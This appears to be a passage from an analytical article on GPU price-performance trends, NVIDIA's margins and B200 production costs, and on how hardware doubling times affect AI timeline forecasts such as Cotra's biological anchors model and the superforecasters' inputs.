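| NVIDIA's comparison, 2016 to 2024 | Rise in speed | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| As presented | 1,050-fold | 0.8 |
| Without sparsity | 530-fold | 0.9 |
| Also using FP16 for both chips | 130-fold | 1.1 |
| Also without the jump to tensor cores in 2017 | 34-fold | 1.6 |

The 34-fold rise in speed still includes the gain from putting two chips in one package. It also doesn't account for price, and buyers paid several times as much for a B200 as for a P100.

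### NVIDIA's margin

A seller can also slow the trend by charging more. SemiAnalysis estimated in March 2024 that the H100's gross margin exceeded 85%, which at $30,000 leaves less than $4,500 for production. For the B200, the production cost is about $6,400, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*:

| Part of the B200 | Cost | Share of production cost |
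|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Chips and memory lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
| Logic chips | $900 | 14% |
| Other parts and assembly | $500 | 8% |

The cost of packaging failures is especially uncertain, at $420 to $1,700. Epoch AI puts the selling price at $30,000 to $40,000, so production accounts for 16% to 21% of the price and the margin is around 80%. NVIDIA's company-wide margin is lower, about 73%, probably because it earns less on the other components in its servers and racks. These production costs exclude research, chip design and software, so NVIDIA couldn't sell at cost for long.

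The logic chips, which hold nearly all the transistors that do arithmetic, make up less than 3% of what a buyer pays for a B200. Even if those transistors were free, the price would barely change, so the stall at 28 nm can't explain much of what data-center GPUs cost. It probably matters more for gaming cards, which use cheaper memory and simpler packaging. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of AI chip production costs across NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic's share stayed at 13% to 14%.

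Price-performance appears to have improved much more slowly from the H100 generation to Blackwell when measured by production cost instead of the price buyers paid. Performance here is again TPP (operations per second multiplied by their bit length). Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to produce. The H100 has the same TPP but 61 GB less memory, which at about $15 per GB would lower its cost to roughly $2,600.

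| Change in TPP per dollar | At production cost | At the selling price |
|---|---|---|
| H100 to B200 | −9% | +69% |
| H200 to B200 | +24% | +69% |

The selling prices are $26,000 for the older chips in 2025 and $35,000 for the B200. If the H100 cost as much as $4,500 to make, the gain at production cost would be 60%, still less than the buyers' gain. On these estimates, much of the buyers' gain from Blackwell came from NVIDIA taking a smaller, though still very large, share of the price. The comparison does not count the benefit of Blackwell's larger and faster memory, which accounts for much of the extra production cost.

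Over a longer period, though, rising margins may have slowed the gains in price-performance. Nobody has published a comparable cost estimate for the P100, but if its margin was 60% and the GB300's is 80%, the price went from 2.5 times the production cost to 5 times. Measured against production cost, the 37-fold rise in TPP per dollar between the two chips would then have been 74-fold, and the doubling time would have been about 1.5 years instead of 1.8.

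Margins slow the trend only while they are rising. Once they level off, chips stay expensive but improve at the same rate as before. If competition pushed the B200's price from $35,000 down to its production cost, buyers would get a one-time 5.5-fold gain in price-performance, equal to about six years of progress at a doubling time of 2.5 years. Bajarin sees little sign of that happening soon, with strong demand for GPUs into 2027 or 2028 and margins around 75%.

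### When the gains might run out

*Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's post on NVIDIA's blog, reports that Dally expects Huang's law to continue. He sees room for still simpler number formats, more sparsity and better circuits for memory and communication. Del Sozzo and colleagues are more doubtful and warn that multi-chip packages, like shorter number formats, may soon bring diminishing returns.

The chips released since Dally's talk support both of them in part. The B300 reaches 14,000 TFLOP/s in FP4, seven times the H100's 8-bit speed. Peak speed in the shortest format therefore doubled about once a year between 2022 and 2025, as in the decade before, but only because NVIDIA again moved to a shorter format. In 8-bit formats, the B300 reaches 4,500 TFLOP/s, only 2.3 times the H100's speed, which gives a doubling time of 2.3 years.

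In late 2022, Epoch AI forecast that GPU speed would stop improving sometime between 2027 and 2035, at a peak of between 100 and 1,000 TFLOP/s in FP32. It modeled speed from the size of transistors and the number of cores, and assumed that transistors can't shrink beyond roughly the scale of an atom. The RTX 5090 passed 100 TFLOP/s in January 2025, with 104.8. If FP32 speed kept doubling every 2.31 years, as it did in Epoch AI's data up to 2021, a single GPU would reach 1,000 TFLOP/s around 2032.

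The forecast assumes no major change in chip design and covers only FP32 speed on general-purpose units. Tensor cores already exceed its limit in shorter number formats, and packages with more chips could exceed it in FP32 too. Computing per dollar, which the forecast doesn't cover, could keep rising after the fastest GPU stops improving, as factories pay off their equipment, defects become rarer or profit margins shrink.

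## How much does the doubling time matter to AI forecasts?

Some forecasters use price-performance to predict when AI will reach a given level. They estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system and when a developer could afford it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numerical estimates were "very much in flux".

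### How the model uses prices

Cotra's report estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People call the model "biological anchors" because Cotra estimated the computing required by comparison with living things, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) explains. One comparison uses the computing a human brain does from birth to age 32 and has a median of about 10²⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP). Another uses all the computing nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved and has a median of about 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most of the weight to three estimates in between, with medians from 10³² to 10³⁷, for training a neural network with the brain's processing power.

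Cotra then compared the requirement with what a developer could buy in each year:

affordable training compute = spending on the training run × FLOP per dollar

Better algorithms lower the requirement over time. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecast, combines the same factors. FLOP per dollar is the total number of operations a dollar buys, so it also depends on how long and how fully a chip runs. If running time and utilization stay the same, FLOP per dollar doubles at the same pace as FLOP/s per dollar.

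The table shows Cotra's assumptions and how much each one adds between 2025 and 2040.

| Input | Assumption | Effect from 2025 to 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling about every 2 years | 100-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubling every 2.5 years | 64-fold |
| Algorithms | Requirement halving every 2 to 3.5 years | 20-fold to 180-fold |

Cheaper hardware accounts for about a third of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output and assumed that price-performance would level off after improving about a millionfold. With these inputs, the chance that a developer could afford the required computing is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

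### Why 2.5 years

Cotra estimated that FLOP per dollar had doubled every three to four years between about 2008 and 2018, but assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years for the future. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a 2022 critique, quotes the reasoning. Cotra gave weight to the recent slow trend because it probably reflected diminishing returns in chipmaking. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer, through more than one change of technology, and Cotra didn't want to extend ten slow years over a period several times as long. A technical adviser also pointed out that NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, improved on the V100 by enough to suggest a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

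Cotra also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold within five to ten years from chips designed for AI. About threefold would come from spending less of a chip's cost on moving data, and about twofold from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. This gain is enough to reconcile the two rates for a while. At a doubling time of 3.5 years, price-performance rises 141-fold in 25 years. The sixfold gain raises that to about 850-fold, an average doubling time of 2.6 years. Keeping up that pace for longer would take new technology, such as optical computing or three-dimensional circuits.

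Cotra called the hardware price forecast the estimate in the report "most likely to be knowably mistaken". Cotra had not read the detailed cost forecasts that chip industry professionals publish or interviewed a hardware expert, and trusted the forecast much less for years after about 2040.

The 2022 critique argued that 2.5 years was too optimistic. It predicted a doubling time of three to four years or longer, with only a 20% chance of a lasting speed-up. It also objected that Cotra used a single number for each growth rate, which made the final forecast look more certain than it was. One commenter replied that adding uncertainty would also make very early dates more likely.

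Another commenter, who works in the chip industry, questioned any long extrapolation. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years and the world economy about every 25, so at those rates a single factory would cost as much as the world's annual output by around 2080. Someone replied that the more expensive factories also produce more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady.

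Since then, measurements have mostly supported Cotra's rate. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.46 years for GPUs released up to 2021, and its spending-weighted figure for 2023 to 2025 is 1.7 years.

### The wrong starting level

Cotra's original estimate for 2020 was 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. It is possible to roughly reproduce this from the price of renting a V100, about $1 an hour. The chip's peak speed is 120 TFLOP/s in FP16, and Cotra assumed that developers used about a third of the peak:

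120 trillion × ⅓ × 3,600 seconds ÷ $1 = 1.4 × 10¹⁷

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra kept the 2.5-year rate but raised the starting level because of three errors:

| Correction | Factor |
|---|---|
| The A100 offered 2 to 3 times as much computing per dollar as the V100 | 2.5 |
| Large companies paid a half to a third of the public rental price | 2.5 |
| Developers had learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed | 1.5 |
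| All three | 9.4 |

A 9.4-fold correction equals eight years of progress at Cotra's rate. Two of the three errors were unrelated to how fast chips improve, so a perfect estimate of the doubling time would not have corrected them.

### The superforecasters' inputs

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests). About 30 superforecasters answered questions that matched inputs to Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their median answers into the model.

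| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (after the 2022 corrections) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the computing required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

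With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance of enough computing for transformative AI by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. Their most optimistic inputs gave 32% and their most pessimistic 7%. The median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090.

Spending was the largest cause of the gap between the forecasts. At the superforecasters' rate of spending growth, the most expensive training run would cost only about $130 million in 2040, while Cotra expected $100 billion, roughly 760 times as much. Over the same 15 years, a doubling time of 2.5 years instead of 4.1 would make price-performance only about five times higher. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress, which offset part of the gap, but they were asked about image classification, where progress may be easier than in AI generally.

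To estimate spending, many of the superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs, and some thought that costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years. Cotra instead asked how much a large technology company could raise if it expected to build transformative AI. Such companies had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and could borrow more.

By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of price-performance was already better than the superforecasters' price forecast for the end of 2024 and outside its 90% interval. The forecast was wrong partly because of poor data. One team noted that five of its eight forecasters had relied on faulty figures, and many of them had used an outdated Wikipedia table, so they predicted prices higher than buyers were already paying. The 4.1-year doubling time rests on this forecast and another for 2050, so it is weak evidence about future chips. Cotra's corrected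 figure was also too pessimistic, though less so.

The 20% isn't the superforecasters' own view either. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while the model gave about 35% with their inputs. The survey defined transformative AI as more than 15% growth in the world economy in a single year.

### Changing only the doubling time

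The effect of the doubling time is easier to see with everything else fixed.

| Doubling time | Rise in 5 years | Rise in 20 years | Rough chance of enough computing by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years (AI chips, 2023–2025) | 8-fold | 3,500-fold | 54% |
| 2.5 years (Cotra) | 4-fold | 256-fold | 46% |
| 4.1 years (superforecasters) | 2.3-fold | 29-fold | 39% |

A 120-fold difference after 20 years moves the probability by only about 15 percentage points. The last column is an approximation. In Cotra's inputs, affordable computing, adjusted for better algorithms, rises by about 6.6 orders of magnitude between 2030 and 2050, while the probability rises by 38 points, or almost 6 points for every tenfold increase. Each order of magnitude changes the probability little because the estimates of the computing required span more than 20 of them.

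A doubling time of 4.1 years would delay the 46% mark by about six years, to around 2056. Cotra's correction to the starting level would bring it forward by about four years. That correction is about as large as the gap that opens over two decades between doubling times of 2.5 and 4.1 years.

The doubling time matters more for dates late in the century. In Cotra's model, spending would reach its cap in the early 2040s and then grow only with the economy, at 3% a year. After that, price-performance would supply about 90% of the growth in the computing a developer can buy. The blogger nostalgebraist went further, arguing that the whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, replied that AI seems on track to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption matters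 little in practice.

### What has driven growth since 2020

The same review compares the model's assumptions with what happened. Its figures come from Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), which used Epoch AI's data to update Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model. The main measure is effective compute, the computing used in the largest training runs multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

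According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Computing alone grew 3.6-fold, and the rest came from more efficient algorithms. The review found both forecasters "pretty close" on spending and price-performance. Their large error was in algorithms, where they assumed gains of 30% a year instead of the actual 200%.

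Cotra's estimate for algorithms came mainly from a 2020 study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to match an older system halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered that rate, reasoning that progress on a narrow test would be faster than progress toward transformative AI. But later research found that efficiency had improved faster on hard tasks at the frontier, where more easy gains remained, than on the old image test. Cotra had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and that forecast turned out worse than the hardware forecast, which had come with the strongest warning.

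Crox's figures allow an estimate of how much of the growth came from cheaper computing. The shares below use logarithms, so each doubling counts equally, whatever its source.

| Source of growth | Cotra's yearly factor after 2025 | Share | Recent yearly factor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.41 | 39% | 2.5 | 37% |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32 | 31% | 1.35 to 1.6 | 12% to 19% |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 30% | 3 | 44% |
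| Total | 2.4 | 100% | about 12 | 100% |

The recent shares can total slightly less than 100% because developers also train models for longer. Crox's total of 12 is slightly above the review's 10.7 because it uses a higher figure for growth in computing. Crox also puts the old assumption at 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, which matches the total in Cotra's column. The spending row is somewhat unfair to Cotra, who expected much faster growth before 2025 than after.

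Hardware improved at least as fast as Cotra assumed, but spending and algorithms grew so much faster than assumed that hardware's share of the total growth was only about half as large. If price-performance had doubled every 4.1 years from 2020 to 2026 instead of every 2.5, a dollar would have bought 2.8 times as much computing in 2026 as in 2020, instead of 5.3 times as much. With total growth of 10.7-fold a year, making up that difference takes about three months. The error in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress compounds to about 150-fold over the same six years.

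This calculation treats the sources of growth as independent, which probably understates the role of hardware. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so cheaper chips may speed up that work too.

Hardware's share may also rise again. Crox expects computing to keep growing at its current pace only until around 2030, because each leading company would then have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on its next data centers. If spending stopped growing while algorithms and chips kept improving at their recent pace, price-performance would account for 21% to 30% of the growth in effective compute and almost all of the growth in physical compute.
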